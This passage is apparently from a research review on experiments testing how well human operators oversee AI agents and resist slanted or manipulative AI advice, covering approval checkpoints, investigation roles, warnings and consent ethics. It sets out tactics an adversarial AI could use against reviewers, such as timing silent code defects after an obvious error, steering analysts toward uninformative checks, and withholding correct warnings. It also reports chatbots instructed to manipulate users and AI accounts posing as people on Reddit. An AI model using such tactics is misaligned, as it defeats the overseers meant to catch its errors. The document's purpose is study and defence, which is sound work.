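The researchers distinguish three levels of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, measured by their ratings of thoroughness and confidence from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is checking an observer can see, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether the person found and fixed the defect.

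These levels often did not match. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. The table shows how far participants got with their checking in those 43 tasks.

| How far the checking got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Compulsory checks only | 6 |
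| General checks, such as rerunning the example supplied | 23 |
| Tests of a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, for example, the program had to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A record of approvals would contain 43 identical entries for these failures, though at most six look like approvals given without checking.

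Lack of knowledge was probably one cause. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

The activity logs distinguished success from failure better than confidence did. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the defect (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra minutes must have gone on repairing the code, so time on task does not measure checking alone. General gaze measures, such as the number of fixations per minute, did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

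Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the pattern holds, an adversary could gain by waiting for one correct result after an obvious error before introducing a silent defect.

This experiment did not vary the agent's presentation independently of its code, so it does not measure manipulation either. It does show that reviewers can put real effort into checking the wrong things and then accept the work with high confidence. An adversarial agent could exploit this by suggesting a check that its faulty work will pass.

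### The passive checkpoint as one condition

Tests that let operators only approve or reject are worth running because many deployed systems offer people little else. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers said they required approval or warnings before risky actions. To find out whether that kind of safeguard stops dangerous actions, researchers should test it as people use it. An experiment that gave operators full logs and an hour to read them would overstate the protection that such a system provides.

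These tests also need few resources, and an organisation can run them during ordinary work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known-bad items into the stream of requests and measuring whether the people on duty catch them. With harmless items for comparison, the organisation could measure both discrimination and the acceptance threshold under real workloads.

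However, results from people who can only approve or reject may not apply to people with a different role. The Singapore Consensus describes agent platforms that also let people edit a proposed action or require them to supervise the agent on sensitive websites. Even within Claude Code, users reject only 3% of requests to run individual commands but 39% of the plans the agent submits. Plans may be easier to judge, or rejecting one may be the normal way to ask for changes. Either way, the low rejection rate for commands does not show that the same people would accept anything an AI proposed.

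The passive checkpoint is therefore better used as one condition among several. The experimenter can randomly assign some analysts only to approve or reject alerts and others to investigate the same alerts with access to the logs, and show both groups neutral and slanted reports. Suppose the results are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Dangerous recommendations rejected | Neutral report | Slanted report | Fall |
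|---|---|---|---|
| Can only approve or reject | 14% | 6% | 8 points |
| Can investigate | 70% | 52% | 18 points |

The slant shifts both groups of analysts by about 0.47 standard deviations, so there is no sign that either is more resistant, although in percentage points it seems to do more than twice as much harm to those who can investigate. Analysts who can investigate reject 52% of the dangerous recommendations after reading the slanted report, while analysts who can only approve or reject turn down 14% after reading the neutral one. In this example, giving analysts access to the logs would prevent far more errors than removing the slant.

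## Tests in which the operator can investigate

An operator who can investigate can look for the evidence that a slanted report plays down. Investigating may weaken the report's steering effect, or strengthen it if the report influences where the operator looks. A test therefore has to record the investigation as well as the final decision.

### One case, step by step

In this invented case, a laptop in the finance department is infected with malware and contacts an unfamiliar address every hour, but the assistant recommends closing the alert. The experimenter randomly gives each analyst a neutral report or a slanted one. The slanted report opens by saying that the traffic resembles a software update and doesn't mention the address's bad reputation until page two. Each analyst has ten minutes. The table covers one analyst who got the slanted report.

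| Step | What the analyst does | What the experimenter measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First judgement | Sees the bare alert and puts the chance of an attack at 65% | The starting point for counting changes of mind |
| 2. Presentation | Reads the report and lowers the estimate to 35% | The effect of the report before any checking |
| 3. Evidence | Opens the update schedule after 2 minutes and an independent reputation service after 5 | Verification rate, and whether the evidence could reveal the error |
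| 4. Questions | Asks the assistant which other machines have contacted the address | Whether an honest answer would reveal the error |
| 5. Flags | Marks the claim about the update as suspect after 6 minutes | Time to detection, correct flags and false alarms |
| 6. Decision | Escalates the alert and disconnects the laptop | Justified overrides and the final steering effect |

The verification rate is the share of cases in which an analyst opens anything beyond the report. A high rate does not guarantee protection, because analysts may open items that can't reveal the error, such as the update schedule when an update really was due that day. Before collecting data, the experimenter should ask experts to list the items that contradict the wrong recommendation, and then count how many analysts open at least one of them. Suppose 100 analysts read each report and 90 in each group open something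 else, but 65 open a revealing item after the neutral report and only 40 after the slanted one. The verification rate is the same in both groups, but the slant has led analysts away from the items that would reveal the error.

The assistant must not be able to influence the independent source. If analysts can look up the address only through the assistant, the adversary also controls the check. The experimenter should record which source each analyst used, because reading more of the assistant's own material is a weaker check than consulting an independent source.

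The operator's questions are the hardest step to control, because each reply becomes part of the presentation. The experimenter can limit the assistant to a fixed set of facts and log every exchange. Even an ordinary AI's mistakes can be hard to detect by questioning it. In the first of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. When the researchers had asked it the same questions directly, GPT-3.5 had got exactly one of each person's four wrong.

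On those 192 questions, participants finished with the right answer 72 times (38%). In 20 of those cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies, so skilful questioning helped in about a fifth of the cases where the AI had been wrong. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver.

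An average time to detection leaves out the analysts who never detect the error, just as time to first fixation leaves out those who never look. It is better to report the share of all analysts who have detected the error by each minute.

An override is justified if the advice was wrong and the analyst's stated reason rests on evidence they found. Without the second condition, an analyst who escalates every alert would get a perfect score on wrong advice. The experimenter should also count how often analysts override correct advice. The analyst's decision has to take effect without anyone else's approval, at least within the simulation. An analyst who can read everything but only approve or reject is still at a passive checkpoint, so the analyst also needs options that the assistant did not offer, such as disconnecting the laptop.

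### Crossing role with presentation

An experiment that gives every analyst the power to investigate can measure the steering effect, but if the effect is small, the slant may simply have been weak. Comparing analysts who can investigate with analysts who can't, all with the same neutral report, shows whether access to evidence reduces errors, but not whether it protects them from a slant. To answer that question, the experimenter has to vary both role and presentation at random and calculate

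change in steering = (slanted − neutral, can investigate) − (slanted − neutral, can only approve or reject).

The table below gives invented results for the share of analysts who wrongly close a dangerous alert, for two kinds of investigation. The experimenter chose alerts of medium difficulty to avoid a floor effect.

| Role | Neutral report | Slanted report | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
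| Can only approve or reject | 40% | 60% | 20 points (0.51 standard deviations) |
| Can open the raw logs and an independent source | 25% | 30% | 5 points (0.15) |
| Can investigate only through the assistant | 25% | 55% | 30 points (0.80) |

Giving analysts access to the logs and an independent source shrinks the steering effect by 15 points. Letting them investigate through the assistant increases it by 10 points, because the slanted assistant also chooses what they find. Even so, analysts who investigate through the assistant make slightly fewer errors with the slanted report than analysts who can only approve or reject (55% compared with 60%). A security team choosing between roles should therefore look at the error rates as well as the change in steering.

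Analysts who investigate also spend longer on each case, and the extra time might help them even without the evidence. The experimenter can check this by adding a group that has to wait just as long before approving or rejecting. All groups should also judge alerts on which the assistant is right.

A change in steering is much harder to detect than steering itself. If each analyst judges one alert, about 95 analysts per group give an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point effect in the first row. Detecting the 15-point reduction takes about 305 in each of four groups, or more than 1,200 in total. With 100 per group, the margin of error on the estimated reduction would be about ±18 points, so a real benefit of investigation could easily look like no benefit.

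### Judging before seeing the AI's advice

Some workplaces also use the first step of the protocol as a safeguard, on the theory that operators who have formed their own view will be harder to mislead. *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) compared this safeguard with showing the advice first. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms in three phases, at least a month apart. They worked unaided in the first phase, with AI recommendations in the second, and with both recommendations and heatmaps in the third. The heatmaps colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI.

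In a study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the BI-RADS scale without telling the radiologists, so the advice was wrong but still plausible. The table shows how often it misled them.

| When the AI's advice appeared | Error counted | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reader's judgement | Reader followed the altered advice | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
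| After the reader's judgement | Reader changed a correct judgement to match it | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Judging first made little difference. Even if all the readings were independent, the 95% interval for the 2-point gap between the first two rates would run from about −8 to +12 points. The two rows also count different errors, because the first includes some readers who would have chosen the wrong category without any advice, while the second counts only readers who abandoned a correct first judgement. Unaided readers were right on 86.2% of the mammograms whose advice the researchers did not alter. If first judgements on the other mammograms were equally accurate, about 155 of the 180 were correct, and readers abandoned 39% of those.

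Judging an image before seeing the AI's answer may offer radiologists little protection because it gives them no new evidence. If the AI then disagrees by one category, they have the same image and a new reason to doubt their reading. AuntMinnieEurope's account of the study still suggests an unaided first reading as part of a safer workflow, along with training on the AI's typical failures. Recording the first reading would at least let a hospital find cases in which a radiologist gave up a correct answer.

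The error rates roughly halved with heatmaps, but the radiologists always saw the heatmaps last. By then, they had read the same mammograms twice and had worked with the AI's advice, so they may have become more familiar with the images or warier of the AI. Giving half of the radiologists the heatmaps before the plain recommendations would have helped to separate these effects from that of the heatmaps. The size of the reduction is also uncertain, since the study's adjusted model gives an odds ratio of 0.56 for following altered advice with heatmaps, while the raw counts give 0.38.

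With only six readers, differences between experience levels are hard to interpret. The least experienced pair erred by following altered advice in 25 of 60 cases (41.7%), and the most experienced pair in 18 of 60 (30.0%). The rates also don't describe routine screening, because half of the mammograms showed cancer and the AI was wrong too often, as in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

The result also may not hold against an adversary. The researchers altered the recommendations. If the heatmaps still came from the original model, some would have conflicted with the altered recommendations and given readers a clue. An adversary who controlled both the recommendations and the heatmaps could make them agree, much as Li and Yin's altered scores supported the AI's prediction.

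### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

Operators who can do their own research are more likely to find new evidence, but they may search for reasons to believe what the AI has told them. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, which closely followed the first half of the protocol, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban.

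For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read an answer and argument from OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave a new estimate. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right (its actual accuracy was 75%). They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without generative AI, and gave a final estimate. This order separates the effect of reading the AI's answer from that of the research.

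Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because their overall shift towards the AI's answer was weaker when it was wrong. But their final accuracy was about 74%, no better than the AI alone. The pattern also appeared in a second wave of participants, who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

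Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports an existing belief. They suggest that participants became surer of the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, someone might confirm that the AI had translated a Lojban word correctly and take this as evidence that it had translated the whole sentence correctly.

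However, people searching the web without the AI might also have been misled on the questions it got wrong. Ten other participants worked without the AI's answers and scored 73%, so they too got about a quarter of the questions wrong. To isolate confirmation bias, an experimenter could take the questions the AI got wrong and randomly hide its answer from half of the participants. If those who saw the answer became more confident in it after research than those who didn't, the AI's answer would have distorted their search. The ten unaided participants were too few for this comparison, and the researchers recruited them separately. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them scored higher than everyone in the main experiment.

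The experiment also tested whether the AI could help people check its own work. A random half of the participants received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. They did no better than the others overall (73% compared with 74%), and slightly worse in the first wave. Although the questions were meant to help, experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

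### Rules written in advance

Operators can also take part earlier, by writing rules that limit what the AI may do. Yan compared the people who judged all 18 actions in the assistant's simulated day with two other groups. One judged only the ten actions that an automated reviewer passed to them. The other first wrote four rules, covering spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data, with each set to "allow", "ask" or "never". Yan uses "overreach" for the seven actions that went beyond the participants' tasks. The 39.6% in the table is calculated from the study's counts.

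| Group | Average requests to approve or deny | Overreach blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Automated reviewer first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| Wrote four rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

People who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who judged every action (95% interval 8 to 32), after adjustment for the mix and order of actions. The gap between rule writers and the automated reviewer, about 15 points, was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended, but these late additions don't explain the gap between rule writers and people who judged every action, which was 25 points among those assigned at random.

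The rules themselves let little overreach through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. They approved 67% of the overreach that the assistant asked them about, compared with 40% among people who judged every action. These rates are not fully comparable, because an action covered by a "never" rule produced no request. But even with those actions counted as blocked, this group blocked less overreach in total than the people who judged every action.

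It is unclear why people who wrote rules approved more. They may have felt they had already dealt with the risks, or taken a request as a sign that the action had passed some check. In the randomly assigned sample, actions that the tasks required also went ahead slightly more often (by 3.8 points). This suggests that the rule writers were more willing to approve anything, not just worse at recognising overreach.

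Participants reported similar levels of control in all three groups, so their ratings would not have revealed the weaker protection. Before the simulated day, they had said how they would want the assistant to handle some of the same actions, but these answers were also a poor guide to what they later approved. When they had answered "never" but later set the rule to "ask", they approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions that came up. The experiment did not vary how the assistant presented its requests, so it shows only that giving the human an additional role can coincide with more errors. A crossed experiment would be needed to test whether writing rules also makes people easier to steer.

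### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Investigation might help partly because operators notice that someone is trying to influence them. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings help people notice and resist manipulation. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or falsely claiming to have human memories, in 10 of its 28 messages. Participants then decided whether to follow its recommendation.

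Some participants chatted beside an animated dog that barked and showed a warning when a separate AI model detected a manipulation tactic. Others got a briefing on the tactics beforehand. Everyone, including the group with no help, could click a flag next to any message they thought was manipulative. Each group had 30 people.

| Help | Followed the manipulative recommendation | Flagged the manipulative message |
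|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings that participants could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Dismissable warnings reduced compliance by 18 points compared with no help (95% interval about 8 to 28). This was the only significant reduction. Warnings that required a written reply had no detectable benefit, although the researchers had expected them to work best. The two kinds of warning did not differ significantly, so the result doesn't show that requiring a reply made the warning less effective.

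Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be distinct outcomes, because the dismissable warnings changed decisions without increasing flags. But flags are a poor measure of recognition here, since a participant who had just seen a warning about a message had little reason to flag it as well. Participants' later ratings are better evidence. On a scale from 1 to 7, people with dismissable warnings rated the presence of manipulation at 3.12 and people with no help rated it at 3.51, a difference that was not significant. With 30 people per group, however, a modest increase in awareness could have gone undetected.

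It is also unclear whether the warnings helped people judge the advice or just made them reject more of it. In one decision, the chatbot recommended a Paris hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the participants with no help chose it, compared with 13% of those with dismissable warnings. Some may have checked the ratings, but anyone who simply rejected the chatbot's recommendation would also have made the better choice.

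Participants also made several decisions after honest messages, and these would help separate the explanations. If people with warnings rejected honest recommendations more often too, at least part of the 18 points would reflect general distrust. Such distrust is plausible because the warnings often misfired. People with dismissable warnings saw an average of about four warnings on the 18 messages that the researchers had intended to be honest. In a sample of 99 such messages, two human coders each found manipulation in only two.

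*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a larger test of a more detailed warning. Its 488 participants asked an AI agent for advice on a topic such as managing money, while the agent secretly tried to move them towards a harmful belief. After the agent's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels on its manipulative replies and could open an explanation of each tactic and the hidden aim behind it.

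On a scale from 0 to 100, participants without the warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and those with the warnings moved 3.3 points. The adjusted difference was 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3). The warnings lowered ratings of how ethical the agent was by 0.85 standard deviations, but lowered intentions to act on its advice by only 0.52.

Few participants responded to the warnings by investigating. In the conversations with warnings, about 40% of participants' messages offered no resistance, and only 1.1% asked for sources or proof. Fewer than 5% challenged the agent about its motives. People who resisted less moved further towards the harmful belief (r = 0.28), but this correlation doesn't show that resistance was protective, because people who found the advice convincing would also have had less reason to resist.

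The warnings used unusually good information, because the labels came from the agent's own plan for each reply. When the researchers asked a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with two human coders was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely above chance. The coders agreed only moderately with each other. A real adversary would not share its plan, so a warning system in practice would have to rely on much less accurate labels. The agent also had instructions to back off when a participant resisted, but a more persistent adversary could keep trying.

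The experiment had no honest agent, so we cannot tell how much of the 12-point reduction came from greater discernment. The same notice might have made people dismiss good advice. Both experiments provide reasonable evidence that telling people about manipulation reduces its influence. They provide much less evidence about operators who notice it unaided, because the experimenters randomised the warnings and not whether people noticed. It would help to compare how often the same person complies after messages they flagged and messages they did not, since more sceptical people may both flag more and comply less.

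### How a flag button changes the test

Operators who are given a button for reporting manipulation can infer that there may be some to find. They may read more closely, distrust the assistant from the start or search for something to report. They could therefore resist manipulation better in the test than they would at work. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, even the group with no help had the button, so without it people might have followed the chatbot more than 71.7% of the time.

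The experimenter can measure this influence by removing the button for a random half of the analysts. In the following invented results, the first two columns show how often analysts accept wrong advice, and the last shows how often they accept correct advice that the assistant presents neutrally.

| | Wrong advice, neutral report | Wrong advice, slanted report | Correct advice, neutral report |
|---|---|---|---|
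| No flag button | 30% | 50% | 88% |
| Flag button | 22% | 30% | 74% |

The steering effect is 20 points without the button and 8 points with it. An experimenter who tested only analysts with the button would underestimate the effect without it by more than half. The button also leads analysts to reject more correct advice, so part of its apparent benefit comes from general suspicion.

Including honest reports helps to detect this suspicion even when every analyst has the button. Suppose analysts flag 55% of slanted reports and 35% of honest ones. Because they flag so many honest reports, d′ is only about 0.5, which is poorer detection than one might infer from the 55% alone. If every report were slanted, an analyst who flagged everything would seem to be a perfect detector.

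A button labelled "ask a colleague to check this" reveals less about the purpose of the test than one labelled "report manipulation", and many workplaces already have something like it. The experimenter can wait until after the last decision to ask directly about manipulation, so that the questions don't influence what the analyst does. The answers won't show when the analyst became suspicious, so time to detection has to be measured from the neutral flags or from changes in the analyst's estimates during the case.

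## What participants are told and how far results transfer

If the experimenter doesn't mention manipulation until analysts have made their last decision, they will have agreed to take part without knowing what the test involves. Informed consent normally requires researchers to explain a study first, so that people can refuse. But analysts who are told that some reports are slanted will look for the slant, and the experiment will then measure how well forewarned people resist it.

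### How much to reveal

| What participants know beforehand | Effect on the measurement | Effect on the participant |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant will slant some reports, and how (full disclosure) | Probably understates steering in ordinary work | Can make an informed choice |
| The assistant may mislead them (general warning) | Makes them warier, perhaps of honest reports too | Knows the main risk but not the details |
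| The study involves some deception, which the researchers will explain later (unspecified deception) | May cause some suspicion, but not of anything in particular | Agrees to be misled without knowing about what |
| Nothing (complete concealment) | Comes closest to ordinary use | Has no chance to refuse |

Warnings can change the result a lot, as they did in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. A sentence on a consent form would probably have less effect, because people read it once, before the conversation starts.

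Jones and colleagues told students in the consent form that some deception was necessary, without saying what it was, and that the researchers would explain everything at the end. Most students in the first experiment still followed an adviser with a good record, so the form can't have made them very suspicious. No group saw a different form, so it is impossible to tell whether the form had any effect.

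US federal rules exempt some brief, harmless experiments from ethics board review. If the experiment involves deception about its nature or purpose, participants must agree in advance to be unaware or misled, according to Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*. UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance Aug 2023* (2023) adds that the hidden information should be unlikely to affect people's willingness to take part, and that researchers may not hide risks or mislead people about anything upsetting. A manipulation study could fail the willingness requirement, and so need board review, because some people would refuse to take part if they knew an AI was going to manipulate them.

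Researchers can also tell analysts that some assistants give slanted reports and ask them to agree not to be told whether theirs does, as drug trials do with placebos. Both groups would start out equally suspicious, so comparing them would still isolate the effect of the slant, though that effect would probably be smaller than in ordinary work. Researchers could measure how much the disclosure reduces it by giving a random half of the analysts a vaguer consent form.

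### Debriefing and the right to withdraw

Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* reproduce the American Psychological Association's standards on deception. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study has significant value and no effective alternative is feasible. They may not deceive participants about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception as early as feasible, no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data.

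An experimenter may want to wait until the study ends to debrief analysts, because those who have finished could tell colleagues who haven't. But an analyst might then go back to work believing that a malicious address is safe. An earlier version of the principles, quoted in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, gives researchers who delay a special responsibility to prevent such harm. Researchers could use invented addresses in the test, so that a false belief has no consequences at work.

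Akbulut and colleagues similarly limited the stakes. They invented the funds, food supplements and non-profit organisations, and a British participant in the policy task could give up at most a £3 bonus. Afterwards, participants got an explanation by video and text and had to take a quiz on it.

A quiz can check that people understood the explanation, but not that their opinions have returned to where they were. Restoring opinions is harder for real policies, such as police use of facial recognition, than for a supplement that does not exist. The experimenter could ask for opinions again after the debriefing and compare people pushed in opposite directions. Any remaining gap would show that the steering still affected their opinions.

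The right to withdraw data can also bias the result. Suppose 40 of 100 analysts close a dangerous alert after a neutral report, and 60 of another 100 do so after a slanted one. If 15 of those 60 withdraw their data out of embarrassment, the rate in the slanted group falls to 45 out of 85, or 53%, and the measured steering effect shrinks from 20 points to 13. Researchers must respect the withdrawals, but they can report how many there were in each group.

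### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025 without users' knowledge. People on this Reddit forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. A second AI model inferred people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts to help tailor the arguments. Some accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers found the AI three to six times as persuasive as human users, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025).

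The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only afterwards. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. The moderators made the experiment public in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) and said they would have refused permission. They also reported that the researchers had switched from the approved "values based arguments" to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission.

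The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that this advice was not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. But it also said the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress. The researchers later decided not to publish.

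Critics rejected the claim of low risk. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argues that the study harmed the forum itself, because members can no longer trust that they are debating people.

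The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that researchers can sometimes do without consent if the risk is low, no other method is available, and the knowledge gained justifies it. Participants must also get a prompt explanation and a chance to withdraw their data. She would have required the moderators' permission too, and thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably made the study more than low-risk.

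People who know they are talking to an AI may argue differently, so the researchers had a reason to conceal it. But they could have chosen a forum whose moderators allowed the study and recruited members who agreed that some replies over the next few months might come from an AI. This would have made participants somewhat warier but given them a choice. Even with the concealment, comparing the AI accounts with ordinary users does not show how much of the AI's advantage came from better arguments, because the accounts could also use personal profiles and invented life stories.

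### How the share of wrong advice changes vigilance

A test is unrealistic if the AI is wrong far more often than it is at work, even if participants don't know the test's purpose. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command in a session. Pesapane and colleagues altered 30% of the AI's recommendations. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, 75% of the answers were wrong, so someone who rejected every answer would have been right three times out of four. In a queue where 98% of the advice is correct, accepting everything usually works, but it fails when the advice on an important alert is wrong.

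Suppose an operator can tell good advice from bad equally well in each setting (d′ = 1.5) and knows the share of wrong advice, w. To make as few errors as possible, the operator should set the acceptance threshold at

c = ln[w / (1 − w)] / d′.

In the table, the slanted report then lowers this threshold by half a standard deviation.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Wrong advice rejected, neutral report | Wrong advice rejected, slanted report | Steering effect | Correct advice accepted, neutral report |
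|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 2.3 points | Nearly 100% |
| 30% | 57.3% | 37.6% | 19.7 points | 90.6% |
| 75% | 93.1% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 50.7% |

The operator's skill is the same in every row. If a security team took the 57.3% catch rate from a test with 30% wrong advice and applied it to a queue with 20 wrong recommendations in 1,000, it would expect operators to catch about 11 of them. In this model, they would catch fewer than one. The steering effect does not transfer either.

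Operators are usually more afraid of missing an attack than of checking a harmless alert. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless check, the best threshold leads them to reject 38% of wrong advice when 2% of all advice is wrong and 96% when 30% is wrong, so the gap is still large. Real operators may adjust less than this because they don't know the exact error rate. But boredom during a long run of correct advice may also make them worse at telling wrong advice from right, an ability the model holds fixed.

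An experimenter can measure these changes by randomly assigning operators to low or high error rates and then giving everyone the same critical case. Low rates take longer to test, because an operator who gets one wrong recommendation in 50 has to judge 50 alerts to provide a single decision about wrong advice.

### Withholding the AI's predictions

One way to deal with wrong advice is selective prediction, in which an AI system withholds predictions that are likely to do harm and leaves those decisions to the operator. Researchers have mostly evaluated this method in simulations, which assume that people who get no prediction will decide as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in the United States.

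Each clinician decided whether to treat the patients in nine cases, based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They handled the first three cases without AI. In the other six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. The remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of a set of predictions, about 90% of which were wrong. The table covers only the decisions to which those predictions applied.

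| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Did not treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level, but clinicians still missed 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with the 31% a simulation would have predicted. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that the message about a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was free of the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have read it that way anyway, or that the predictions still on the screen brought other conditions to mind more easily.

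The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the 11-point increase. A group that worked without AI throughout would have shown how much of the increase came from these effects. The comparison between the two AI groups was randomised, and it suggests that withholding bad predictions reduced unnecessary treatment but not missed treatment. The effect of removing advice has to be measured with people. An adversary might also exploit the way clinicians respond to missing advice by withholding a correct warning, without stating anything false.

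### Participants, stakes and time

Experiments with students and online workers are cheaper than those with clinicians, but the tasks may be unlike an operator's work. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people found hard. In a preliminary test, 90 students got 47% of them right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A trained analyst would more often be confident and right about familiar alerts, so the study's persuasion rates may overstate how often analysts would be persuaded about those alerts, though perhaps not about unfamiliar attacks.

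Training does not make people immune to misleading AI output, as Dratsch and colleagues found with radiologists. Among Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points for physicians and by 18 points for physician assistants and nurse practitioners, but the study was too small to test the difference between the groups. Experiments with online workers can identify presentations that might mislead operators. Measuring the size of the effect then requires testing the operators themselves, in the country and on the type of task in question.

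Payment is a weak substitute for being responsible for a patient. The clinicians received a $50 gift card for about 20 minutes' work, and their mistakes could not harm any patient. Real responsibility might make them check more carefully, but it might also make them follow the AI more often, if a mistake is easier to defend when the software recommended it.

Short sessions don't capture what operators learn, or stop noticing, over months. When the AI withheld its predictions, clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed 2 percentage points more of the needed treatments than they did without AI, while clinicians new to these tools missed 13 points more. Experience may have taught the first group how to interpret a missing prediction, but they were also older and more likely to be physicians, so the cause is uncertain. Following new users for several months would be more informative.

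Simulated tools can also remove an operator's defences. Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants leave the browser window, because a search would have revealed that the non-profits were invented. The results are therefore weak evidence about operators who can check a claim elsewhere. Test alerts in an organisation's live system avoid this problem, because analysts there have their usual sources. Employees should agree to such tests in advance, and they can refuse freely only if the results do not affect their jobs.

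### What to report

Readers can judge whether a result applies to their own operators only if the researchers describe the study's conditions in enough detail. The table gives an invented example for alert triage.

| Item | Example of what to disclose |
|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% of recommendations were wrong, and analysts knew only that errors were possible |
| Adversary strength | The experimenters tried 20 slanted reports in a pilot, chose the most effective and retested it on new analysts |
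| Operator's powers | Analysts had ten minutes, could open the logs and an independent reputation service, and could disconnect machines |
| Feedback | Analysts learned the outcome of alerts they escalated, but not of those they closed |
| Exclusions | Two analysts in the neutral group and 15 in the slanted group withdrew their data |
| Preregistration | The main outcome, sample size and analysis were public before data collection began |

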